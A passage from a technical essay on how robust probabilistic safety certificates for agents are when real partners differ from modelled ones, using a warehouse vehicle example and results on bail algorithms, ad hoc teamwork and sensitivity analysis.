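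The membership test is also harder to pass. If the true risk is 0.001, 299 encounters have a 74 percent chance of passing without contact. At a site with an outside share of 0.5 percent, well within the breakdown value, a sample of 331 partners has an 81 percent chance of including at least one outsider. If the sample includes one outsider, the operator needs about 525 partners to support the same claim.

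If the operator treats outsiders as the worst case, the partner class helps only where checking membership is cheaper, easier or safer than observing harm. Checking can be safer because an observer can classify people in the aisles before the vehicle runs, provided the same people will be there later. Testing for harm means running the vehicle among them, and if the true risk of contact were 5 percent per encounter, 299 encounters would produce about 15 contacts. Checking can also be cheaper, for example when a badge reader already logs everyone who enters, and it is easier when harm appears late, as with a data leak that a company discovers months afterwards.

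The difficulty of the check depends on how the class is defined. If the class is everyone who moves no faster than walking speed, a speed sensor can show whether the partner in each encounter belongs to it. If the class is a set of policies, a badge shows only a person's job, and even watching the person may not reveal rare behaviour. Partners whom the observers cannot classify have to count as outsiders in a worst-case calculation, so if they make up 1 percent of encounters, the site is already over its limit.

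The formula also assumes that the sample represents future encounters. A sample taken in spring does not include the temporary staff who arrive before Christmas, and 331 encounters with the same 20 workers provide less information than 331 encounters with independently chosen workers.

If harm from outsiders is limited to h = 0.1, the operator needs to show only that s is below 9.1 percent, and 32 sampled partners without an outsider are enough. But the operator must also support the limit on h. At 95 percent confidence, that takes 29 encounters with outsiders and no contact, which would require about 1,450 encounters in total at an outside share of 2 percent. The operator could pay cyclists to ride through the aisles, but then the limit would hold only for people who ride like them. Combining the claims about s and h also reduces the guaranteed confidence from 95 to 90 percent.

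Neither kind of sampling is practical for much smaller tolerated risks. At τ = 0.0001, both tests need around 30,000 encounters or more. The operator would instead have to keep outsiders away, for instance with a locked gate, and show that the gate works.

### An experiment with judges and a risk score

Worst-case bounds can still answer practical questions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses them to compare a judge with an algorithm in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, the judge either releases the person on a signed promise or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history, estimates the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The experimenters randomised whether the judge saw this recommendation,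 and analysed 1,891 cases.

They counted two kinds of error: releasing somebody who then commits a new crime, and demanding cash from somebody who would have committed none. The experimenters could not observe the second error, because nobody knows what a person who had to post bail would have done after an unconditional release.

This gap does not affect the comparison between the judge with and without the recommendation. Random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike, so the proportion of people who would commit no new crime if released is the same in both. If the judge correctly releases more of these people in one group, the number of unnecessary bail decisions in that group must be lower by the same amount. The difference in errors can therefore be calculated without knowing the total for either group. Showing the recommendation to the judge made no statistically significant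 difference.

The algorithm never decided a case alone, so comparing it with the judge gives only a range of possible results. The study's preprint (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) lists how often the two agreed.

| Algorithm's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge without recommendation | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Algorithm bail, judge release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
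| Algorithm release, judge bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these cases cancel out of the comparison. When the judge released someone against the algorithm's recommendation, the records show what happened. The only unknown cases are those in which the judge demanded bail and the algorithm recommended release, because the data do not show which of them was wrong.

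If both kinds of error count equally, each unknown case can move the difference in error rates by one case in either direction, so the range is twice as wide as the share of unknown cases. The group in which the judge saw the recommendation has the smaller share, 7.4 percent, and random assignment allows the researchers to use it for both comparisons. The range is therefore at most about 15 percentage points wide. In the warehouse, an unknown share of 7.4 percent would be far too large, because the bound on the risk would be about 7.5 percent and only 1 percent is tolerated. In the court data it was small enough for some conclusions, partly because disagreements with known outcomes were about twice as common as those with unknown outcomes.

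The clearest result was that the algorithm alone would impose unnecessary bail more often than the judge. The two generally did not differ significantly in how often they released someone who then committed a new crime. Which is better overall depends on how bad each error is. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime, the results favour the judge. Below that ratio the results are inconclusive, and they do not favour the algorithm at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration, because the data cover only about 40 percent of the cases in the full experiment.

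The same bounds apply to an algorithm that was not part of the experiment, as long as researchers can compute its decision for every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied them to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and found that it too would require unnecessary bail more often than the judge.

They also looked for a rule for when to replace the judge's decision with the score's recommendation, allowing replacement only where it would reduce errors even in the worst case. The best rule they found followed the recommendation only for people with high scores on all three risks. It lowered the worst-case error rate by 0.4 percentage points.

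## When partners behave almost like the modelled ones

The bound based on the outside share is useless if every partner differs slightly from the model. Suppose all the warehouse workers hesitate a little less often than the designer assumed. None of them belongs to the class, so the outside share and the bound on the risk are both 100 percent. But workers who behave almost as modelled should face almost the modelled risk. The gap between the actual and modelled risks depends on how much the workers' behaviour differs from the model at each step and on the number of steps.

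### The distance at a single step

Suppose that a vehicle is approaching. The modelled worker stops with probability 0.90, walks on with probability 0.08 and steps back with probability 0.02. For the real worker, the probabilities are 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. The *total variation distance* between the two is half the sum of the absolute differences,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) and q(a) are the two probabilities of action a. Here it is ½ (0.01 + 0.01 + 0) = 0.01. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the workers have no action in common. *MINT* (2026), a paper on how agents learn from rewards, gives an equivalent definition: the largest difference between the two probabilities of any set of outcomes.

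The distance also measures how hard it is to tell the workers apart. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, consider an observer who must guess which of two equally likely sources produced an observation. The best guess is right with probability ½ + ½ TV, which is 50.5 percent for a single action in our example.

The per-step distance ε is the largest such distance across all the situations that can arise during the encounter, where a situation includes what has already happened.

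### From one step to a whole encounter

Mathematicians use a *coupling* to get from one step to 100. They link the random draws of two processes so that the processes agree as often as possible, while each keeps its own probabilities.

In the example, each worker stops with probability at least 0.89, walks on with probability at least 0.08 and steps back with probability at least 0.02. These shared probabilities add up to 0.99, so with probability 0.99 we draw one action from the shared part and give it to both workers. With the remaining probability of 0.01, the modelled worker stops and the real one walks on. Each worker's actions keep their original probabilities, and the two workers differ with probability 0.01, which is the total variation distance and the lowest probability any coupling can achieve.

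Now imagine two encounters with the same vehicle and the same chance events, such as a wheel slipping. One has the modelled worker and the other the real one. As long as the workers have acted alike, they are in the same situation, so they also act alike at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They act alike for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. A contact in the real encounter requires either a contact in the modelled one, which has probability at most δ, or a difference at some step. The risk R with the real worker therefore satisfies

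R ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), an influential paper on training agents, uses the same argument to compare an agent's policy before and after an update.

For the warehouse vehicle, with ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the workers act alike throughout with probability at least 0.366. The bound is 0.001 + 0.634 = 0.635, more than 60 times the tolerated risk. Setting the bound equal to τ gives the breakdown value

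ε* = 1 − (1 − τ + δ)^(1/T) ≈ 0.00009,

or a difference at about one step in 11,000. A good approximation is (τ − δ)/T, so doubling the length of the encounter halves the distance that the operator can accept.

| Per-step distance ε | Bound for T = 10 | Bound for T = 100 | Bound for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.011 | 0.096 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.096 | 0.633 |
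| 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.635 | 1 |

It would be very hard to show that real workers are this close to the model. At the breakdown value, even the best possible observer, after watching an entire encounter, would correctly tell a real worker from a modelled one only about 50.5 percent of the time. If several workers are in the aisle, their distances from the model add up, as *Order Matters* (2023) shows for teams of agents. With five workers, each could differ from the model by only about 0.00002 per step.

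The bound is more useful for short sequences. Bian and Abate apply it to a made-up weather model, which they simplify so that ε is 0.001. In the simplified model, the probability of two consecutive rainy days in the next three is 0.3654, and the bound guarantees that this is within 0.003 of the original model's value. The actual error is about 0.0004.

As T grows, the bound approaches 1, so a small ε does not support a certificate that has no time limit. According to *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024), two systems that are close at every step can differ greatly in their probability of ever reaching a given state.

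### Why the bound is high, and how to lower it

Bian and Abate prove that no smaller upper bound on the change in probability can hold for all pairs of systems at per-step distance ε. In a warehouse version of their example, the modelled worker never enters the vehicle's path, while the real one enters it with probability 0.01 at each step and is hit whenever that happens. Over 100 steps, the modelled risk of a collision is zero and the real risk is 0.634.

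Most real differences are less dangerous. A worker who stops more often than modelled is safer, but the total variation distance treats an extra 0.01 probability of stopping the same as an extra 0.01 probability of stepping into the path. It also ignores how unlikely the action was under the model. If the modelled probability of stepping into the path was 0.00001, an extra 0.01 makes it about a thousand times as likely. Limiting the ratio of the two probabilities, instead of their difference, would exclude such an increase.

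The operator can lower the bound by finding out where the differences occur. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the bound that replaces the largest distance with an average over the situations that arise in the model. Suppose the real worker differs from the modelled one by 0.05, but only while the vehicle is reversing, which happens in one step out of 1,000. The largest distance gives a bound of 0.995. With the average, the differences over 100 steps add up to 100 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the bound falls to 0.006, which the operator can accept.

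The extra sensor that limits harm from outsiders helps here too. If it keeps the probability of contact at or below h = 0.1 once the worker has departed from the model, the bound becomes δ + h(1 − (1 − ε)^T), and the breakdown value again rises about tenfold, to 0.0009.

Comparing behaviour too coarsely can make the distance look smaller than it is. Bian and Abate criticise a looser definition of closeness that links situations in a chain if each is nearly as risky as the next, and compares only the probabilities of ending somewhere in the chain. Such a chain could run from the edge of the aisle, where contact never happens, to the middle, where it always does. If one worker goes to the edge and the other to the middle, the definition counts them as close, although their probabilities of contact differ by 1.

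### Training an agent for its worst partner

Research on teamwork with strangers usually measures an agent's *return*, its total payoff over an encounter, instead of the probability of one harmful event. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) derives a similar bound for returns and proposes two ways to train agents that cope better with new partners.

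In ordinary training, an agent meets a fixed set of partners equally often and learns to maximise its average return. It may then do badly with a few of them. Villin and colleagues add an imaginary opponent who decides how often each training partner appears. In the *maximin* game, the opponent tries to make the agent's expected return as low as possible, and the agent tries to make it as high as possible:

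max_π min_β U(π, β).

Here π is the agent's policy, β is the distribution over training partners and U is the expected return. The opponent can always choose the single worst partner, so the solution is the policy with the highest worst-case return on the training set. With finitely many training partners, the result is the same whether the agent or the opponent chooses first.

This game can go wrong if there is one partner with which every policy fails, because the opponent then always picks that partner and the agent learns nothing. The second game therefore uses *regret*, which is the return of the best possible policy with a given partner minus the agent's own return. The agent minimises its largest expected regret. If every policy fails with a partner, that partner causes no regret, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing it. However, researchers first have to find the best policy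 for each partner, which takes a lot of computing.

The guarantees extend to new partners if the training set is an *ε-net*, which means that every new partner is within distance ε of at least one training partner. Villin and colleagues do not halve the sum of absolute differences, so for a single partner their distance, d, is twice the total variation distance: d = 2ε. If ρ is the largest payoff in one step, they prove that the returns with two partners within distance d differ by less than

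dT²ρ/2 = εT²ρ.

The maximin policy's worst return with any new partner is thus less than εT²ρ below its worst return in training. For regret, the bound is twice as large because the best possible return can also change. The bound grows with T² because one unusual action early can change the payoff at every later step, whereas a contact counts only once. The published proof drops a small term at each step. The stated result still holds when payoffs are never negative, as in both games that Villin and colleagues use, because the coupling argument then gives an even smaller bound.

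Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why bounds of this kind are often too high. The usual proofs add a new error at every step, even after the total exceeds the probability available. Lobel and Parr track the probability the two processes still have in common, and obtain the lowest possible bound for given errors in the model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how researchers train the model, not from better analysis.

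### The bound in a three-round game

Villin and colleagues first tested their agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 4 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over three rounds, a player's return is between 0 and 15.

The nine training partners included one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that copies the agent's previous move. The agent also had to play against a copy of itself. The researchers then tested it with 512 random partners drawn from within d = 0.5 of the training partners, a total variation distance of 0.25. At this distance the bound allows the return to change by up to 0.25 × 3² × 5 = 11.25 points, three quarters of the range. Lobel and Parr's formula gives about 6.3 points. Neither figure gives a useful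 guarantee for a policy whose worst return in training was 3. For regret, the allowed change is 22.5 points, more than the game's highest possible return.

The measured changes were far smaller.

| What the training optimised | Worst return, training partners | Worst return, test partners | Worst regret, training partners | Worst regret, test partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst return (maximin) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
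| Worst regret | 2.26 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 4.35 |
| Average return | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 5.63 |

The maximin policy's worst result came from playing against its own copy, and changing the partners cannot affect that result. We therefore can't conclude from it that partners within this distance can do little damage.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find the worst partner. If none of 512 random partners pushes the return below some level, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.6 percent of partners drawn in the same way would do so. The worst partner may be much rarer. Suppose it must deviate almost as far as allowed, in the harmful direction, in five different situations, and that a random partner does this independently with probability 0.1 in each. Then only one random partner in 100,000 is that bad. An opponent who deliberately searches for such a partner could find one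 much faster, as the attacks on Go programs showed.

The sampling may even have made the test easier. Eight of the nine training partners never act at random, so a random change makes them less extreme. For example, the partner that always defects now sometimes cooperates, which gives the agent more points. This may be why the worst returns of the other two policies rose.

The payoffs give the maximin policy a guarantee that the sample cannot. To get 3 points from a partner that always defects, the policy has to defect for as long as its partner does. If the partner never cooperates, the agent gets 1 point in each round, or 3 in total. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 points in the first round it does so. The policy therefore gets at least 3 points against every possible partner, however different from those in the training set. But two copies of the policy never cooperate with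 each other, so they get 3 points each when they could have had 12, which explains the regret of 9.

The test partners were close to the training set only because the researchers drew them that way. A partner in this game can face 21 histories (one before the first round, four before the second and 16 before the third), and its policy gives a probability of cooperating after each. The researchers would need at least 2²¹ training partners, or about two million, to have one within a total variation distance of 0.25 of every possible policy. People in a warehouse have many more options, so nobody could build such a set for them without strong assumptions about how they behave.

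### Returns and regrets in a shared kitchen

The second test was a video game in which two cooks prepare tomato soup in a cramped kitchen. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners with different attitudes to risk and to the other player's rewards, then trained the agents with them. They then created ten new partners using the same procedure and a different random seed. The results cover two kitchens and three training runs.

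| What the training optimised | Worst return, training partners | Worst return, new partners | Worst regret, training partners | Worst regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst return (maximin) | 225.3 | 66.0 | 266.0 | 266.4 |
| Worst regret | 144.3 | 65.1 | 230.7 | 248.2 |
| Average return | 96.8 | 33.6 | 357.6 | 327.1 |

The maximin policy's worst return fell by 71 percent, from about eleven soups to three, although the same procedure generated the new partners. Training for the worst case still helped, since this policy's worst return with new partners was about twice that of the policy trained for the average. With a third set of partners, from the public test collection Melting Pot, its worst return was 224.9. Results with one new population therefore only weakly predict results with the next. The experiment does not test the bound, because the researchers did not measure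 how far the new partners were from the old ones.

The maximin policy's worst regret hardly changed with the new partners. This may be because some of them were so hard to work with that even the best possible agent would have delivered few soups. A random agent's results support this explanation. It delivers very little, so its regret is close to the best possible return, and its largest regret fell from 505.4 with the training partners to 445.0 with the new ones.

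We can't tell from the figures how much of the fall was due to the partners, because the worst return and the worst regret may come from different partners. The best possible return with the partner that gave 66.0 could have been anything up to about 332. The regrets are also estimates, because the researchers estimated the best possible return by training a separate agent for each partner. If that agent fell short of the best possible return, the true regret is higher.

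A safety certificate has to limit harm, not regret. Suppose a cyclist rides so recklessly that even the best possible vehicle would hit them in 5 percent of encounters. A vehicle that matches this rate has no regret, but its risk is five times a tolerated limit of 1 percent. Villin and colleagues likewise recommend using the worst return when an agent must never fall below some threshold, and give the example of casualties in surgery. Regret helps the operator decide how to reduce harm. If regret is high, a better agent would improve the result, and if it is low, the operator has to change the partners or keep them away.

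Some regret is often unavoidable. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents simultaneously pick one of two objects each and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible partner always picks the first object and another always picks the second. The agent cannot know which partner it has, so no policy is best with both. The paper also warns that partners trained to maximise an agent's regret may learn to sabotage it, so it requires each partner to be capable of working well with some teammate. That requirement is sensible in research on cooperation, but a certificate based on such partners would not cover a partner that sabotages everyone.

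### When the agent estimates the partner's type

A family of partners with a few parameters is much easier to cover. Ghosh and colleagues tested their agents in a game of collecting fruit in which two numbers between −1 and 1, the partner's preferences for two kinds of fruit, fix its behaviour. A grid with a spacing of 0.25 has only 81 types and leaves no possible type further than 0.18 from the nearest grid point. Their guarantee depends on the distance e between the partner's true type and the type for which the agent chose its policy. Compared with an agent that knows the true type, the loss of reward is at most

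eαr/(1 − γ) + I√(2βe) r/(1 − γ)².

In this formula, r is the largest reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. α limits how fast rewards change with the type, β limits how fast the partner's behaviour changes with it, and I measures how much the partner's actions affect what happens next. If they have no effect, I is zero and the second term disappears. The square root arises because the condition on behaviour uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence.

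The square root makes the bound weak for small errors. With γ = 0.99, the value in the experiments, the total reward cannot exceed 100r. If α, β and I are all 1, an error of 0.01 in the type gives a bound of about 1,415r, far above that maximum. The bound is informative only if the error is below roughly 0.00005.

The guarantee also requires that similar types behave similarly. Ghosh and colleagues note that this assumption is natural for partners who choose better actions more often, but not always, and whose preferences vary smoothly. The assumption fails for partners who follow sharp rules. Suppose a worker's type is the distance at which the worker stops for a vehicle. Workers with limits of 2.0 and 2.1 metres have almost the same type, but when the vehicle is 2.05 metres away, the second always stops and the first never does. The total variation distance there is 1 and the Kullback–Leibler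 divergence is infinite, so no finite β works. A purchasing program that accepts any price up to a fixed limit causes the same problem.

The error in the estimated type also does not always shrink as the agent sees more. In the fruit game, the estimate sometimes remained far off because partners with different preferences behaved alike. Ghosh and colleagues' agents still did much better than agents with a fixed policy, since a wrong type that predicts the right behaviour does limited harm.

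Agents can also fail to learn from their partner's behaviour. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to adapt to a partner during a cooking game. The training partners had learned the game by trial and error, while the test partners followed hand-written rules. Over 100 episodes with the same test partner, the agents' scores barely improved. Two methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, and an agent that acted at random also averaged 7.4. In one kitchen, with the least helpful type of partner, the two methods scored −18.0 and −23.4, while random play scored zero. These were fairly small networks trained only on this game, so general-purpose models may adapt better. But a certificate that relies on the agent to identify its partner needs separate evidence that the agent can identify partners unlike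 those it trained with.

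## When a sensitivity parameter limits how wrong the partner model can be

A worker whose per-step distance from the model is small may still take a rare and dangerous action a thousand times as often as modelled. The *sensitivity parameter*, Λ, excludes this by limiting the factor by which real probabilities may differ from the modelled ones. With Λ = 2, an action with a modelled probability of 0.00001 has a real probability of at most 0.00002. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that such multiplicative limits are common in research on cause and effect, where statisticians use them to allow for unrecorded causes.

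### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

In the 1950s researchers knew that smokers developed lung cancer much more often than nonsmokers, but they could not run an experiment that made people smoke. Some hidden trait, perhaps genetic, might have led the same people both to smoke and to fall ill. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that such a trait would have to be extremely strong to explain the whole association.

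Paul Rosenbaum later expressed this strength as a number, Γ. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* defines Γ as the largest factor by which the odds of treatment may differ between two people with the same recorded characteristics. The odds are the probability of getting the treatment divided by the probability of not getting it. If Γ is 1, no hidden cause affects who gets the treatment. Researchers raise Γ until a hidden cause could account for their result. In one analysis of smoking data, the link with lung cancer holds even at Γ = 5, where one of two apparently similar people could have five times the other's odds of smoking.

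The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares a person with the average of everyone who has the same record:

1/Λ ≤ odds(action | record, hidden cause) / odds(action | record) ≤ Λ.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, apply this model to sequences of decisions. In one of their examples, doctors treating diabetes consider a patient's kidney function, but a model built from insurance claims may include only blood sugar. Anyone who learns from such data may then attribute differences in patients' outcomes to a treatment when kidney function caused them.

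### One factor for the whole encounter

A warehouse camera records workers' positions and speeds, but not whether they are tired or in a hurry. The partner model therefore describes the average behaviour of workers with the same recorded position and speed. If a tired worker's odds of taking each action differ from that average by at most a factor of Λ, the probability of each action is at most Λ times the modelled probability. Using Λ for the warehouse extends the method, because the research on hidden causes does not cover certified agents and their partners.

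The simplest version applies the factor once. Suppose that every possible course of an encounter is at most Λ times as likely as in the model. Adding up the courses that end in contact gives

R ≤ Λδ.

The breakdown value is τ/δ = 10, because a tenfold increase takes the risk from 0.001 to the tolerated 0.01.

This version suits a model that has the right types of worker in the wrong proportions. In the earlier example, the designer assumed that one worker in ten was new, but in December half were. New workers were therefore five times as common as assumed, and experienced workers were less common. With Λ = 5, the bound is 0.005, which is above the actual average of 0.003.

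*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) gives this factor another meaning. In the paper, an imaginary opponent can change the probabilities at every step, but the product of all the changes is limited to a fixed factor. The paper proves that the highest expected cost the opponent can cause equals the average cost in the worst part of the original distribution, which is the worst tenth for a factor of 10. In the warehouse, if a contact counts as a cost of 1, the worst tenth of modelled encounters includes all the contacts, so its contact rate is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. An operator who accepts Λ = 10 is thus asking whether the site would still be safe if every day were like the worst tenth of encounters.

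### A factor at every step

If the worker's action probabilities can exceed the modelled ones by a factor Λ at each step, the factors multiply:

R ≤ Λ^T δ.

For T = 100, the breakdown value falls from 10 to 10^(1/100), or about 1.023. With Λ = 1.05, the bound is already 0.13.

| Factor Λ at every step | Bound for T = 10 | Bound for T = 100 | Bound for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 |
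| 1.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.0016 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.0093 | 1 | 1 |
| Breakdown value | 1.26 | 1.023 | 1.0023 |

A real worker could reach this bound. Suppose a worker walks ahead of the vehicle with their back to it, and contact happens only if they never look round during the 100 steps. If the modelled probability of not looking is 0.933 at each step, the risk of contact is 0.933^100, or about 0.001. If the worker is wearing headphones and the probability is actually 0.98, only 5 percent higher, the risk is about 0.13.

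The risk does not compound in this way when a single careless step causes the contact. If the probability of such a step is the same at every step, raising that probability by 5 percent raises the total risk by at most 5 percent, to 0.00105. The designer therefore needs to know whether harm requires one unusual action or a long run of ordinary ones.

Finding the steps at which the model could be wrong also helps. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) extends the marginal sensitivity model to several periods, each with its own Λ. Suppose the warehouse model is reliable except at five crossings, where real probabilities may be 1.5 times the modelled ones. The total factor is then 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the bound is 0.0076, which the operator can accept.

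### The same compounding in medical records

Researchers met this problem in *off-policy evaluation*, the task of predicting from past records how well a new policy would work. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an artificial example, restated here in medical terms. Half of the patients will recover and half will not, whatever the doctors do. The doctors have a vague sense of who will recover and treat those patients slightly more often. With Γ = 2, they treat patients who will recover with probability 0.59 at each step and the others with probability 0.41.

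After ten steps, patients who will recover are 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as the others to have received treatment every time. So about 97 percent of the patients who always received treatment recover, even though the treatment does nothing. More records would not correct the false conclusion that the treatment works, and would make it look more certain.

Namkoong and colleagues obtained much better results by assuming that a hidden cause affects only one decision. They simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over at most five steps. Only the initial decision about antibiotics depended on a hidden cause, with a true Γ of 5. Their method showed that giving antibiotics at the start was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a cruder bound showed this only up to 1.75.

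The cruder bound multiplies the weight of every bad outcome by Γ and divides the weight of every good one by Γ, even if the resulting probabilities do not add up to 1. The better method requires them to add up to 1, but this would help little in the warehouse because contact is so rare. Raising the probability of contact from 0.001 to 0.01 requires the other probabilities to fall by only 0.9 percent.

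Other researchers have had to choose between restrictive assumptions and wide bounds. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) excludes hidden causes that past actions can influence, because allowing them might require bounds that are "exponentially conservative". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that when hidden causes can affect every decision, the bounds become uninformative after a few periods.

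The error also depends on how long a hidden cause lasts. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* that if a new hidden cause arises independently at each step, the error in the predicted total reward grows at most in proportion to (Γ − 1)T². If hidden causes persist, a standard method can be wrong by a fixed share of the highest possible reward, even when Γ = 1 and past decisions did not depend on the hidden causes.

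The warehouse operator can look for signs of lasting hidden causes in the recordings. Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that, under certain conditions, such a cause makes the past useful for predicting what happens next, even when the present situation is known. If workers who ignored the vehicle a minute ago are more likely than others in the same position to ignore it now, the camera is failing to record a lasting cause, perhaps headphones. In such cases, Bruns-Smith and Zhou recommend collecting better data instead of using their method.

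A lasting trait weakens the certificate less if δ comes from counting contacts over whole encounters. The recorded encounters then include workers with headphones, so δ already reflects their higher risk, and only their share of future encounters can change. The operator can therefore use the bound Λδ instead of Λ^T δ. A designer who calculates δ from average probabilities at each step cannot use the smaller bound.

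### Limiting the average ratio instead of the largest

A limit on the largest ratio depends entirely on the most extreme change. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio over everything that can happen:

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

Here p(x) is the real probability that an encounter takes course x, and q(x) is the modelled one. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. If we only distinguish between encounters with and without contact, the divergence cannot increase, so the real risk R must satisfy

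R ln(R/δ) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − δ)) ≤ D.

With D = 0.1 nats, R can be as high as about 0.037, which is 37 times the certified risk. The same divergence could raise a coin's probability of heads only from 0.5 to 0.72. A limit on the average ratio is therefore weakest for rare events, which safety certificates mostly deal with. The breakdown value for the vehicle is about 0.014 nats per encounter.

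The divergence has an advantage in long encounters because its values at each step add instead of multiplying. The worker from the previous section stops with probability 0.89 instead of 0.90 and walks on with probability 0.09 instead of 0.08. This gives a divergence of about 0.00066 nats per step, or 0.066 nats if the worker differs this way at all 100 steps, which bounds the risk at 0.028. For the same worker, the bound based on total variation distance was 0.635, and the ratio bound is vacuous because 0.09/0.08 is 1.125, and 1.125^100 exceeds 1,000. The divergence bound is the tightest of the three, but it is still nearly three times the tolerated risk.

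Neither the ratio nor the divergence can account for partner types missing from the model. If the model contains no cyclists, it assigns zero probability to a cyclist's behaviour, and multiplying zero by any finite factor still gives zero. Encounters with cyclists therefore have to count towards the outside share.

### Finding a plausible value

According to Bruns-Smith and Zhou, the data cannot reveal Λ directly. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose Λ based on their prior beliefs unless another method can provide a reference. In the paper's study of an American job-training programme, the random assignment of eligibility provides that reference. A warehouse could obtain one by staging encounters with randomly chosen workers.

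More often, researchers compare the hidden cause with known ones. They leave a recorded variable out of the analysis, measure how much this changes the result, and ask whether a hidden variable could plausibly matter more. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of treatments to prevent lung cancer, where a hidden variable more important than smoking is very unlikely. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, build the comparison into the limit itself:

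hidden influence ≤ Γ × measured influence.

Γ here has a different meaning from Rosenbaum's. It is the number of times stronger the hidden influence may be than the measured one.

For the warehouse, we can use experience as the known variable. New workers had a risk of 0.0055 per encounter, compared with an average of 0.001. If the designer had never recorded experience and the site later hired only new workers, the actual risk would have been 5.5 times the certified risk. The breakdown value is 10, so an unrecorded difference would have to affect risk about 1.8 times as much as experience does before the risk became unacceptable.

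That comparison depends on easily manipulated choices. On a logarithmic scale, which is natural for factors that multiply, the breakdown value is only 1.35 times the influence of experience. An operator who compared it with a weaker variable, such as shoe size, could make the certificate look extremely robust. McClean and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is "open to potential abuse" for this reason. They also warn that leaving out one variable at a time can mislead when several carry similar information, because the others compensate for it. If the camera records both age and years of service, removing either may change very little.

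The measured influence is an estimate, and McClean and colleagues find that ignoring its uncertainty can make a result look more or less robust than it is. This uncertainty is large when harm is rare. If a site has recorded three contacts among new workers and one among experienced workers, its operator knows very little about the ratio of the two groups' risks. The operator could compare a more common event instead, such as a worker coming within a metre of the vehicle, but would then have to assume that contacts differ between the groups in the same way.

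*Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) proposes a test of whether the proposed limit, Γ, is large enough to cover the recorded differences that remain between matched groups. If it isn't, Γ is probably too low, because hidden differences add to the recorded ones.

In the experiments with simulated customers, the ratio for unneeded actions was well within a factor of 10 per encounter. The ratios for single messages are much larger, since very short messages were about 29 times as common among people as in the simulator's conversations. A limit of 1.023 at every step is far too small to cover partners like these, although most differences in style probably have no effect on harm.

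### When two assumptions fail together

Each breakdown value so far holds only if the rest of the certificate is right. The operator can tolerate an outside share of 0.9 percent if the modelled partners are exactly as certified, or a factor of 10 if there are no outsiders. But an outside share of 0.8 percent and a factor of 5, each within its own limit, together give a bound of 0.013, which is too high.

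The economists Masten and Poirier study such combinations. Their *breakdown frontier* is the boundary of the set of combinations for which a conclusion still holds. If the risk with an outsider is at most h, the frontier for the warehouse is

Λ = (τ − sh) / ((1 − s)δ).

| Outside share s | Largest acceptable Λ if h = 1 | Largest acceptable Λ if h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 8.0 | 9.8 |
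| 0.5% | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.8% | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| 2% | none | 8.2 |
| 5% | none | 5.3 |

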